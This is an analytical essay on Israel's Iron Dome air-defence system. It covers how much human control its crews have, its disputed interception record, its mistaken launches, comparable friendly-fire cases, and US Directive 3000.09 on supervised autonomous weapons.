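# Iron Dome as a case of supervised autonomy in defensive weapons

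## How Iron Dome works and who decides to fire

Iron Dome is an Israeli air-defence system that shoots down short-range rockets, mortar shells and drones. Israel has used it in combat since 2011. Its software predicts where each incoming rocket will land, selects the ones worth stopping and plans the interception. A small crew supervises, with only seconds to act. Iron Dome is therefore often cited in the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Many governments and experts who worry about such weapons are comfortable with this one. But public accounts disagree on whether a soldier has to press anything before it fires.

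The rockets Iron Dome stops are cheap and mostly unguided, accurate enough to hit a town but not a chosen building. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, the armed movement Hezbollah fired almost 4,000 of them into northern Israel in five weeks. About a quarter hit populated areas. They killed more than 40 people, and a quarter of a million fled, according to the journalist Dan Raviv's history of the project, Moment's *Inside the Iron Dome* (2018). Shachar Shohat, a former commander of Israel's air defences, writes in *Ten years since Iron Dome's first interception* that Israeli aircraft destroyed Hezbollah's mid-range launchers early in the war but did little damage to the short-range ones. The alternative was to shoot the rockets down in flight, but there is little time to do so. A rocket fired at a town close to Gaza can leave under 15 seconds for the decision to intercept, and one fired from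 several kilometres further back lands in under a minute.

Israel chose Iron Dome in 2007 from fourteen proposals. Defence minister Amir Peretz pushed it through despite doubts among generals, on condition that each interception cost less than $100,000 and that the system be ready in 30 months. The state-owned arms company Rafael led the project and developed the Tamir interceptor missile. Elta made the radar, and a software firm, mPrest, wrote the command software. In the first test, in June 2009, the Tamir failed to launch because a cable was wrongly connected. A month later it launched before the test director had finished the countdown, and hit its target. Israel deployed the first battery near Beersheba on 27 March 2011, and on 7 April the system intercepted its first rocket, fired from Gaza at Ashkelon.

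A battery has a radar, three or four launchers with up to 20 Tamir interceptors each, and a battle management and weapon control system (BMC). The BMC is the software and control post that predicts impact points, chooses targets and plans interceptions. One battery can defend up to 150 square kilometres, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

People who write about autonomous weapons classify them by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, the system engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human *on the loop*, the system selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls these supervised autonomous weapons. With a human *out of the loop*, the system selects and engages targets and no person can intervene. If an interceptor stays in its tube when the operator does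 nothing, the human is in the loop. If it launches anyway, the human is either on the loop or out of it.

Sources define these categories differently. Sowemimo (2026) describes humans as out of the loop when the machine needs no input beyond activation, but an on-the-loop system could also fit that description whenever its operators don't intervene. *The Irony of the Iron Dome* (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, 2016) reports that the legal scholar Michael Schmitt classed Iron Dome as a "human-supervised" autonomous weapon. A footnote in the paper places Schmitt's category under "human in the loop" because overseers can override the system. Under the definitions above, the power to override puts the human on the loop.

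### One engagement, step by step

The radar picks up the rocket soon after launch. It can detect targets up to 70 km away, but it also detects other objects, so the first step is to establish that the object is a rocket. Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, an Iron Dome officer interviewed in April 2017 for Ynet's *Trigger fingers*, said the system also picks up birds and clouds. According to Hayadan, an Israeli science site, mPrest's chief executive, Natan Barak, told an industry meeting that helicopters can resemble ballistic missiles because of the way they move.

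As the radar tracks the rocket, the BMC extends the measured path to the ground and compares the predicted impact point with a map of protected areas. The battery doesn't fire at a rocket heading for open ground, which saves a great deal of ammunition. When Rafael's engineers designed the system, the army had observed that only about a quarter of the rockets from Gaza landed where they could hurt Israelis. Among rockets that reached Israel, the share threatening populated areas was 24% in 2014, 36% in 2021 and about 40% in 2022, according to The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*. An operator named Elisha explained in Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel's Iron Dome* that a battery that uses up its missiles on stray rockets has none ready for those heading into a city.

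For each rocket that threatens a protected area, the software compares plans for stopping it, matching targets with launchers and interceptors. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* reports over 800 plans per target within a few seconds. Barak gave a figure of 820 in the Hayadan talk, and in Globes' *Iron Dome developer*, from November 2012, he said the software offers hundreds of solutions within about a second. The best plan destroys the rocket high up, ideally over open ground. Plans must also respect no-fire zones and keep clear of friendly aircraft. Barak said the system does not intercept if an aircraft might be at risk.

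Then the launcher fires. The radar guides the Tamir by data link through the middle of its flight, and a small radar seeker in the missile takes over near the target. The Tamir's warhead explodes close to the rocket and sprays it with fragments, so the missile doesn't need a direct hit. An interceptor that finds no target destroys itself in the air so that it doesn't fall intact on people below.

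### What it takes to ignore a rocket

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the predicted impact point. Suppose a rocket leaves the ground at a speed v of 300 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees, and ignore air drag and the motor's burn time. Its range is v²/g, or 90,000 divided by 9.81, which is about 9.2 km, and its flight time is 2v·sin 45°/g, or about 43 seconds.

Range grows with the square of speed, so a 1% error in measured speed becomes a 2% error in range and moves the predicted impact by about 180 metres. A one-degree error in compass direction moves it about 160 metres sideways. Tracking the rocket for longer makes the prediction much more accurate. At the top of the arc, a 1% error in speed moves the predicted impact by only about 46 metres, because the rocket has just 4.6 km left to travel. But by then almost 22 of the 43 seconds have passed, and the interceptor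 still has to climb to meet the rocket. Real rockets are harder to predict than this because drag affects their path and homemade ones wobble.

With an error of 180 metres, a rocket that the software expects to land 100 metres beyond the last house may come down among the houses, so the BMC needs a safety margin around each protected area. People choose the map and the margin ahead of time. A narrow margin lets rockets through, while a wide one wastes interceptors that the defenders may need for the next salvo. Armstrong's *Modeling short-range ballistic missile defense and Israel's Iron Dome system* treats this kind of misclassification as one of the factors that determine how well the defence performs.

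Nobody has to press a button for the system to ignore a rocket. According to Defense Update, only rockets that the software has marked as threats trigger interception plans and a request for approval. A crew that approved each launch would still leave the software to make most of the choices about what to ignore. Elisha argued for keeping soldiers involved because a child might be playing in a sandy area outside the city and the radar would not pick that up. A map of protected areas can miss such a case, but it is less clear how a soldier in a control trailer would learn about the child in time.

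### Who presses the button

The accounts of the launch itself conflict directly.

| Account | Whose view it gives | What triggers the launch | Control implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Update | A technical description from the period of testing | The operator approves the proposed plan, picks another or overrides the system | In the loop |
| Moment | A history based on the project manager, Chanoch Levin | An automated system; five soldiers monitor it, with no time to push a "Fire!" button | On the loop, or out of it if they also have no time to stop a launch |
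| Israel Today | Elisha, an operator | A soldier presses the firing switch | In the loop |
| Ynet | Kisilov, an officer who commanded an interception | The officer on shift decides | In the loop |
| Richemond-Barak and Feinberg | Two academics writing on the law | The system engages "without human interference" | On the loop, given the power to override |

According to Moment's history, which supports Levin's account, less than 15 seconds is too short for a human decision. Kisilov said that an officer has 15 seconds at most, usually less, and has to decide anyway. Because both accounts concern the same short window, they can't easily be reconciled by supposing that Iron Dome fires automatically at rockets launched nearby and waits for human approval when rockets have further to fly.

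Kisilov described a night in February 2017, near Eilat, when the screen showed four targets coming from the Sinai Peninsula. He judged that they were a barrage and checked with a technician, who was seeing slightly different data and also saw a threat to the city. Kisilov then decided to intercept. This all took 14 seconds. "There's no such thing as auto-pilot," he said. His account is believable because, if the software needs about a second to produce a plan, people have most of the 15 seconds left.

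The number of rockets is a better candidate than range. A saturation attack, unlike four rockets on a quiet night, involves so many simultaneous projectiles that people cannot handle each in time. In May 2021 militants in Gaza launched as many as 130 rockets in one attack, Joanna van der Merwe wrote for the think tank CEPA. If 36% of those threatened populated areas, as in that year's fighting overall, about 47 needed to be intercepted. A single crew approving them one by one in 15 seconds would have about a third of a second for each. Israel had ten batteries at the time, though, and ten crews sharing the load evenly would have about three seconds per rocket, which is enough to press a switch but probably not to check anything.

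Iron Dome may have more than one mode, with crews approving launches in light fire and the software launching by itself in heavy fire. Every account in the table could then be true of some situation. This is an inference, however, and none of the five describes a change of mode. Or the accounts may mostly agree on the facts and differ on what counts as deciding. An engineer who has automated the tracking, the choice of target and the plan may feel that the system makes the choice, while the officer who presses the switch at the end may feel that he does. Each also has some reason to lean that way, because the engineer can take credit for the system's speed and the officer for his judgement.

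Kisilov's testimony seems the strongest evidence of what soldiers do in practice, because it describes a particular engagement first-hand. Moment's passage describes what the designers intended before the system had fired at anything. Israel Today's article is less precise (it calls the Tamir heat-seeking, while CSIS describes a radar seeker), but Elisha's statement is consistent with Kisilov's. Automatic fire would matter most in a very large barrage, which neither soldier described in any detail.

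Israel has not published the operating rules that would show who decides to fire. They would have to cover what the system does if the operator does not respond, whether one approval can cover a whole salvo, and who may switch to automatic fire, if such a mode exists. This mattered in practice in March 2018, when Iron Dome launched interceptors although no rockets were coming.

### The combat record

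Israeli officials have reported high interception rates from the start. According to figures CSIS collects, they claimed to have intercepted 85% of about 400 threatening rockets in November 2012 and 735 of roughly 800 in the summer of 2014. In May 2021 militants fired over 4,000 rockets from Gaza. Officials reported a rate of 90% against rockets selected for interception, while other analyses put interceptions at 1,428 of 1,500 rockets approaching populated areas, or 95%. Maital (2021) gives the same 1,428 in *Iron Dome* and adds that some 60 to 70 rockets hit populated areas. The claimed rate for the fighting of August 2022 was 97%.

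These rates leave out the rockets that Iron Dome ignored. Militants launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells in the summer of 2014, so 735 interceptions come to about 16% of everything launched. Leaving out the ignored rockets is reasonable because Iron Dome is designed to let harmless ones fall, but it means the rates show little about how well the system chooses which rockets to intercept. The rate stays the same if the software wrongly ignores a rocket that hits a house, and it goes up if Iron Dome shoots down a rocket that would have landed in a field.

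Some outside analysts doubt even the narrower claim, a dispute Armstrong (2018) reviews in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel*. Theodore Postol and Richard Lloyd separately studied videos and photographs of interceptions and argued from the Tamirs' approach angles that most attempts probably failed to destroy the rocket. Lloyd estimated the true success rate at 30 to 40%, and Postol put it below 5%. Official counts for 2012 also differed, with the army reporting 58 hits on urban areas and the police 109. Iron Dome's defenders replied that amateur footage is a poor basis for such estimates, and that deaths and damage claims per rocket fell after the system arrived.

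The problem with the second reply is that Israel was also building shelters and improving its sirens. Armstrong therefore uses property damage, which shelters don't prevent, to estimate that Iron Dome intercepted less than 32% of all hazardous rockets in 2012 and between 59 and 75% in 2014. These figures include rockets heading for towns that no battery covered, so they should be lower than the official ones. Even so, Armstrong concludes that the 2012 performance may have been overstated. The 2014 estimate is hard to reconcile with Postol's.

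Since 2023 the system has faced much heavier fire. Hamas opened its attack of 7 October 2023 with thousands of rockets, and wars with Hezbollah and Iran followed. Iron Dome is the lowest layer of Israel's defences, and results against Iran's ballistic missiles mostly reflect other systems. Those results include Fetter and Wright's (2025) estimate that Israel stopped 80 to 85% of the ballistic missiles it engaged in April 2024. In May, the US ambassador to Israel disclosed that Israel had sent Iron Dome batteries and crew to the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war. Hezbollah's broadcaster Al-Manar, citing Israeli media, reported that the group had fired at least 7,285 rockets and drones since late February (*اعلام العدو*, 2026).

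Rocket fire has continued on a smaller scale. In June 2026 Israeli air defences shot down two rockets from Lebanon, the first since the renewal of a ceasefire (Kraus and Ben Kimon, 2026, *IDF intercepts 2 rockets fired from Lebanon as Hezbollah tests Israel again*). That month *IDF, US need to make the third Israel-Iran count*, an analysis in The Jerusalem Post, warned that Israel had fewer interceptors left across its defences. If Tamirs also run short, crews and software will have to let through some rockets that they would once have stopped.

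## Iron Dome's mistaken launches and what its crews did

Shortly before midnight on 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel launched a volley of interceptors after the system misidentified machine-gun fire as rockets heading for the community of Zikim. The gunfire came from a large live-fire exercise held by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza. Sirens sounded across the region, and thousands of people ran for shelter.

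The volley consisted of ten interceptors according to *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018), but about 20 according to *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross). At around $50,000 per interceptor, it cost between half a million and a million dollars. In November 2015, gunfire inside Gaza had also led the Ashkelon battery to fire one interceptor, which exploded in midair without a target. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) attributed the launch to recent upgrades that had made the system highly sensitive.

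In 2018 the air force had deliberately raised the system's sensitivity because Palestinians were planning demonstrations in Gaza over the following weeks. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, told reporters the next day that the system had detected something that "acted like a ballistic missile in every way". A bullet fired high into the air can look like this to a radar, which measures position and speed, because it follows the same kind of arc as a rocket whose motor has burnt out. Bullets return a much fainter echo than rockets, so a less sensitive setting would probably have filtered them out, though Haimovich did not say which setting the air force had changed.

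Haimovich denied any human or technical error. This is right in a narrow sense, since the system did what people had set it to do. A more sensitive detector misses fewer rockets but raises more false alarms, and Haimovich said the air force was always trying to balance the two. Any mistake was in how many false alarms the air force had chosen to accept.

"We had five seconds to decide," Haimovich said. He said the battery commander had acted professionally and made the proper decision to intercept. A person therefore apparently approved the launch, as in Kisilov's account of the night near Eilat, but this commander had only about a third as long to decide. The system was showing a threat to Zikim, and the main reason to doubt it was the heavy gunfire in the Hamas exercise. Haimovich did not say whether the commander knew about the exercise or had anything to check the track against.

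### Did the false alarm cause an attack?

That night Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas observation posts in northern Gaza. *IDF destroys Hamas targets in response to gunfire* (Savir, 2018) says the shelling destroyed both. The reports mention no casualties. If the tanks were responding to rockets that were never fired, an error in a defensive system had led to an attack.

The military gave another reason for the tank fire, according to *Hamas machine-gun fire into Israel triggers Iron Dome interceptors* (Siryoti, 2018). It said the tanks were responding to machine-gun fire into Israel and acknowledged that there had been no rockets. Gross suspected that the tank fire was based on a mistaken belief that Hamas had aimed its exercise at Israel.

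I think the false alarm probably contributed, even if the military's stated reason was sincere. According to the military's statement, soldiers identified the "unusual machine-gun fire" after the sirens sounded. Without the sirens and the interceptors, the military might not have responded to gunfire from an exercise. The press reports don't give the time of the tank fire, so it is unclear whether commanders had already ruled out rockets when they ordered it. Either way, people chose to shell the posts, and they didn't have to make that choice in five seconds.

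### A fighter jet and a drone in May 2021

During the May 2021 fighting, Israeli aircraft were attacking Gaza through the same airspace where Iron Dome was intercepting rockets. One interceptor nearly hit an Israeli F-15. Crews on the ground noticed the error and ordered the missile to self-destruct seconds before impact, according to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict*. The pilots learned of it only after they landed and found shrapnel damage.

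Two Israeli television channels gave different explanations. Channel 12 reported, according to Israel National News, that the battery had fired at a rocket and the interceptor then changed direction and locked onto the jet. The EurAsian Times' *IAF’ F-15 Fighter Jet Almost Shot-Down By Israeli Iron Dome* contrasts this with a Channel 13 report that the battery had mistaken the F-15 for a rocket and fired at it. The military confirmed the incident but did not settle which account was correct.

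If Channel 12 was right, the decision to launch was sound and the missile's guidance went wrong afterwards, so more care before the launch would not have helped and only someone watching the flight could have saved the jet. If Channel 13 was right, the system or its crew misidentified an aircraft, and any soldier who approved the launch missed the error. In both versions, the crew must have been able to see that the interceptor was closing on a friendly plane, and had only the rest of the interceptor's flight to act.

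This incident is the best public evidence that supervising Iron Dome can work, because people overrode the system and doing so made a difference. But the shrapnel shows that they acted late. The incident also counts against the assurance from mPrest's chief executive that the system does not intercept when an aircraft might be at risk.

In the same war an Iron Dome battery shot down an Israeli Skylark surveillance drone. According to a preliminary inquiry reported by the broadcaster Kan 11 (The Jewish Press, 2021), the system had identified the drone as hostile and the operators decided to intercept it. The inquiry blamed human error but also found that the battery had followed its protocols. The drone belonged to an artillery unit, while the air force runs Iron Dome. The drone's operator had not coordinated the flight and did not answer a query about it.

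The battery's crew therefore saw an unidentified aircraft approaching Israel from Gaza, and nobody who might own it had replied. How long the crew had is not public, but there was evidently time to ask, and more time would have helped only if somebody had answered. The drone probably could not identify itself either. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* considers it very unlikely that drones of this size carry the "identification friend or foe" equipment that military aircraft use to answer an electronic challenge.

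The same problem recurred on 19 May 2022, when operators near Lebanon fired two interceptors at an Israeli drone they had mistaken for one of Hezbollah's. Both missed. In Ynetnews' *Iron Dome triggered on Lebanon border after misidentification* (2022), the military says that "the air defense soldiers launched interceptors", which is further evidence that soldiers make the final decision, at least in quiet periods. Ynetnews' *First alert in months along northern border* (2026) reports that a battery in the north fired at a flock of birds on 2 January 2026.

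Nobody has published a rate for such errors. The closest figure comes from Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden of the US Marine Corps, who said in a talk on 1 May 2024 that 40% of the drones Israel knocked out were its own. Trevithick (2024), in *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones*, notes that Pruden did not say what period or place the figure covered. Pruden also did not name a weapon, and his example was of troops on the front line in Gaza who see a small drone and have seconds to react, so the figure is not an error rate for Iron Dome. It also depends on how many enemy drones there were to shoot down. An army that flies many drones against an enemy with few could reach 40% while shooting down only a small fraction of its own.

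### Why crews fire when in doubt

The preference for firing is easy to justify when a detected threat can only be a rocket or nothing at all. An interceptor reportedly costs $50,000. If, for illustration, a rocket hitting a town does $5 million of damage and interceptors always work, then holding fire costs p × $5 million on average, where p is the probability that the threat is real. Firing costs $50,000 either way. Firing is therefore cheaper once p exceeds 50,000/5,000,000, or 1%, which means a crew could launch at 99 false targets for every real rocket and break even.

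That threshold rises to 10% if the crew sends ten interceptors at one doubtful object, and higher still if interceptors are scarce. False alarms raise it too because, as Gross points out, they teach people to ignore sirens. The opposite error is failing to stop real rockets. Defense Mirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone* describes a battery that malfunctioned during the 2021 war and let rockets through to Ashkelon. Given that risk, a commander would need a strong reason to hold fire to save $50,000.

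A crew needs to be much more certain before firing if the object might be a crewed aircraft. Suppose it is either a rocket or a friendly jet, and that the jet and its crew are valued at $100 million, again only for illustration. The expected cost of firing is then $50,000 plus (1 − p) × $100 million, which is less than p × $5 million only when p exceeds 100.05/105, or about 95%. Even a 1% chance of hitting the jet adds $1 million to the expected cost, so the threat must be at least 21% likely to be real to justify firing. Anyone who objects to putting a price on pilots' lives will want more certainty than these figures require.

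So a crew should fire on the slightest suspicion when a mistaken launch would endanger nobody, but hold fire unless nearly certain when it could hit a crewed aircraft. The crew may not know which case it is in until it has identified the object. Raising the sensitivity makes sense over a town with an empty sky but is dangerous when jets are flying through. Being able to abort makes early firing less risky, but the F-15's crew survived by seconds. Small drones are closer to the first case because nobody is on board, and The War Zone suggests that armies may come to accept losing some of them to mistaken launches.

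### When the aircraft had people in it

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system with a longer range than Iron Dome's, shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs what went wrong. The Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, using criteria based on such missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado did not answer the Patriot's friend-or-foe query. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system, so it fired. About a week later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. Two of the system's 11 engagements in the operation, or 18%, were therefore against friendly aircraft.

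Part of this problem is usually called automation bias. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe it as a tendency to trust automated results and disregard information that may contradict them. They recommend that systems require a person's active consent, because operators who only step in when something looks wrong tend to stop paying attention. But they make an exception for when there is almost no time, which is often the case with Iron Dome. It is hard to say whether automation bias affected its crew in 2018, because it isn't clear that the commander had any contrary information to disregard.

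The crew of the USS Vincennes might not have shot down Iran Air Flight 655 if they had trusted the cruiser's Aegis air-defence system more. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. As Bode and Watts explain, Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and its old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain ordered the launch four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, and all 290 people on board died. The captain of another American ship, the USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis, and judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

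A person gave the order on the Vincennes and had four minutes to decide, far longer than the five seconds Haimovich gives for an Iron Dome crew. The outcome was still much worse, because he had wrong information and the target was full of people.

### Bode and Watts on nominal control

Bode and Watts conclude from accidents like these that air defence operators often control their systems in name only. Over decades, they argue, engineers have automated one task after another and left operators watching a screen. The operators lose practice and lose track of the wider situation, yet they are supposed to step in when the machine fails. Even where the rules require approval, operators may have only a few seconds to veto the machine's decision. Since 1987 US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked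 on the Patriot for years, says that in practice a "warm body" at the control station is enough to comply.

They think control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and what is happening around them, and can question its choices. This standard is stricter than having an abort button, and close in spirit to the Red Cross's demand for effective supervision. They also worry that governments have come to treat the operators' reduced role as normal without debating it.

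Their evidence is a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems and a detailed study of accidents. Many of the close-in systems in the catalogue take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, which leaves operators little time to think. Besides those involving the Patriot and the Vincennes, the accidents include the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

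I find the Patriot case convincing and the others less so. The Vincennes crew misread a display that was correct. The missile launcher that destroyed Flight 17 was working without its usual separate radar and command vehicles, and nobody knows how much of its operation was automatic. In Tehran the crew was probably firing manually. These cases show that people identify aircraft badly under pressure, which is a serious problem, but it isn't clear that automation created it.

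Studying accidents also creates a selection problem, because it leaves out the occasions when operators prevented one. The F-15 near miss was one of these, and it happened three months after the study came out. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and did not know the rules under which crews use these weapons. They say very little about Iron Dome itself. Their report counts it among the 28 systems, but the contents list of Watts and Bode (2021), *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, has 27 entries, and Iron Dome isn't one of them.

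The best reply comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, even though it wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In a 2020 document that Bode and Watts quote, the campaign says that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions and not people, and allow a person to override them. On this view, people exercise much of their control before the shooting starts, when they choose the protected areas and the settings. Bode and Watts answer that control at the moment of use matters most.

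The 2018 launch fits the campaign's view fairly well. The officers who raised the sensitivity had more influence over what happened that night than a commander who had five seconds to act, and the interceptors themselves hurt nobody. The campaign has more trouble explaining May 2021, when Israel's own jets and drones were flying among the rockets and the surroundings were therefore no longer controlled.

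## Supervised autonomous weapons in Paul Scharre's work and Pentagon policy

The campaign's reasons for accepting Iron Dome and Phalanx resemble those Paul Scharre helped write into Pentagon policy eight years earlier. Scharre, who served as a sniper in Afghanistan, led the group that drafted DoD Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and published a book on autonomous weapons in 2018.

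In *Army of None*, Scharre reports that more than thirty nations have supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships and bases against saturation attacks. In an earlier CNAS paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries whose defensive systems have a supervised autonomous mode. Their count doesn't show how often crews use that mode.

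Navies wanted supervised autonomous weapons because a crew could have too little time to respond to several missiles at once. A radar 15 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 25 km away, because the curve of the earth hides it. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives 84 seconds later, which is enough time for a practised crew to identify it and fire. If eight arrive together, the crew has about ten seconds for each. If the eight fly at 900 metres per second, the crew has three and a half seconds for each.

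### What Phalanx and Aegis leave to their crews

Phalanx, the last defence of many warships, is a close-in weapon system with a six-barrelled gun and its own radars. It can fire about 75 rounds a second. One radar looks for objects closing fast on the ship, and a computer checks their speed and course against preset limits. A second radar then tracks the target and the bullets so the computer can correct the aim. In automatic mode, Phalanx does all this and opens fire without a human command. The crew chooses when to switch that mode on and can stop the gun, but a missile at 300 metres per second crosses the gun's effective range of about 1.5 km in five seconds.

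Phalanx can also fire at the wrong object. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in an automatic mode when it fired at radar decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had launched, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis links a warship's main radar to missiles with a far longer range than the Phalanx gun, so it is much more likely to encounter aircraft that are no threat. Its crew also has more settings to choose from. In the least automated setting, a person starts every engagement. Others automate more of the preparation but still wait for a person before firing. In Auto-Special, the most automated setting, Aegis follows rules that officers have written in advance, which can specify, for instance, a contact's speed, height and direction. It launches by itself at anything that fits those rules unless the crew blocks the launch.

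A ship can therefore switch between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop without changing equipment, so "supervised autonomous weapon" describes Aegis only in some of its modes. The same would be true of Iron Dome if its crews do switch to automatic fire in heavy barrages.

### Harpy, and what makes a weapon autonomous

The Israeli Harpy is a drone that carries a warhead and searches for enemy radars. It can search for over two and a half hours across up to 500 km, and when it finds a radar, it attacks without human approval. Scharre classifies it as fully autonomous.

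Harpy is a much simpler machine than Aegis, but Scharre writes that "freedom, not intelligence" defines an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz explain that people confuse the two because "autonomy" can refer to how much a person controls a machine, how complex the machine is, or which task it performs, and these vary independently. A landmine and a toaster both run on simple switches with nobody in the loop, but the mine is more worrying because of its task.

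The Pentagon's definitions lead to the same view of Harpy. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select either an individual target or a "specific target group", but the directive's 2023 edition added that a general class or type of target does not count as such a group. An officer who launches a Harpy chooses an area and a class of target, enemy radars, without necessarily knowing which radars it will find. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) concludes that Harpy was arguably an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense as early as the 1990s.

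In practice, the Harpy differs from Phalanx because more can change before it strikes. Phalanx fires within seconds at something close to its own ship and coming towards it. A Harpy's target may be hundreds of kilometres from the person who launched it, and in two hours somebody could park a mobile radar beside a hospital.

Scharre and Horowitz also write that autonomous weapons, however people define them, generally don't exist yet, and that a definition covering "wide swathes of existing weapons" is almost certainly wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the directive Scharre had helped to draft, which explicitly counts supervised weapons as autonomous. By that definition, Phalanx in automatic mode, which navies have had since about 1980, is an autonomous weapon. The directive's approach seems better, because a definition designed to exclude familiar weapons makes it too easy to assume that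 they are acceptable without asking why.

### Does Iron Dome belong in the category?

The book's main list of supervised autonomous weapons includes Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortars. It also includes the Israeli Trophy and the Russian Arena, which shoot down missiles aimed at armoured vehicles. Iron Dome is not on the list. Scharre has named it elsewhere, including in a 2024 essay for Foreign Affairs and in interviews, so people who cite the book for it are citing the wrong work.

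Scharre's book gives four features that supervised autonomous defences share, whether or not Iron Dome has them all. They protect bases and vehicles with people in them, they target objects rather than people, people supervise them in real time, and those supervisors are beside the weapon, so they can shut it down by hand if it malfunctions.

Iron Dome targets objects such as rockets, which matters to Scharre because deciding whether to attack a person can require moral judgement that intercepting a rocket does not. In 2004, his sniper team watched a girl of five or six report its position to the Taliban. By his reading of the laws of war, the soldiers could have shot her, but they all knew it would have been wrong.

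A rule against targeting people stops a machine from attacking soldiers on foot, but it doesn't stop one from mistaking a plane for a missile. The F-15 that an Iron Dome interceptor nearly hit in 2021 and the airliner that the Vincennes shot down were both objects with people inside.

Crews supervise Iron Dome in real time, although in a large barrage they may have too little time to check anything. Iron Dome fits the other two features less well. It mostly guards towns such as Ashkelon, where the people under the rockets are civilians who have no part in running it or choosing its settings. On a warship, the people who would die if Phalanx missed can also switch it off, and they have every reason to make its settings neither too cautious nor too aggressive. But the presence of civilians in the towns makes the case for having a defence much stronger.

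Iron Dome's launchers are also dispersed, and the crew fires them remotely from a control post. If a launcher didn't respond to a stop command, nobody would be next to it to cut its power by hand. It's not clear how much this matters. When the crew saved the F-15, the missile was already in flight, so having someone beside the launcher wouldn't have helped.

### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

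The directive sets conditions for all autonomous weapons and specifies which ones need special permission. Most must pass a senior review, in which three top officials approve the weapon before formal development and three approve it again before the military fields it. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but a former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that many inside the department believed it did, while outside advocacy groups imagined a stockpile of killer robots.

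Supervised weapons for local defence can skip that review. The exemption appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and the department changed it when it reissued the policy under the same title in 2023.

| Part of the exemption | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" | Little; an operator is a person who operates the platform or weapon |
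| Targets | Anything, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "materiel targets" | New wording for the same rule |
| Purpose | "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same | None |
| Bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | "Static defense of installations with personnel", including networked defence from elsewhere | The weapon may stand away from the base |
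| Crewed vehicles and ships | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" | One ship's weapon may defend another |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if supervised and aimed at materiel | A new exemption, not limited to local defence or urgent attacks |

Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the new text was "not a major policy change". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also thought it clarified the policy more than it changed it. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, agrees that much of the update is clarification, but writes that the networked-defence clause "expands the set" of permitted weapons, because the old text required people to be in the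 same place as the weapon.

Scharre is right about ships and vehicles, where the old word "onboard" plainly had that effect. The 2012 wording is less clear for bases, because a launcher a few kilometres outside the fence could arguably still have provided "static defense" of a manned installation. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is the larger change. Scharre points out that the Pentagon can now put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

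Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements. The military must test them realistically, review their legality and train their operators. Their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the department has never defined precisely. A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time that fits its commander's intentions, and the 2023 text added the same requirement for area.

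A supervised weapon must also let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. A crew with a third of a second per rocket can't judge and cancel individual launches. It could still stop the whole battery, but that would leave the town undefended during a barrage. The definition doesn't specify whether being able to stop the whole battery is enough.

### The US Army's two batteries

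The directive binds only the American military, so it doesn't apply to Israel's crews. But in 2019 the US Army agreed to buy two Iron Dome batteries, mainly as a stopgap against cruise missiles, and these would have to comply. How the directive applies to them depends on how the Army uses them.

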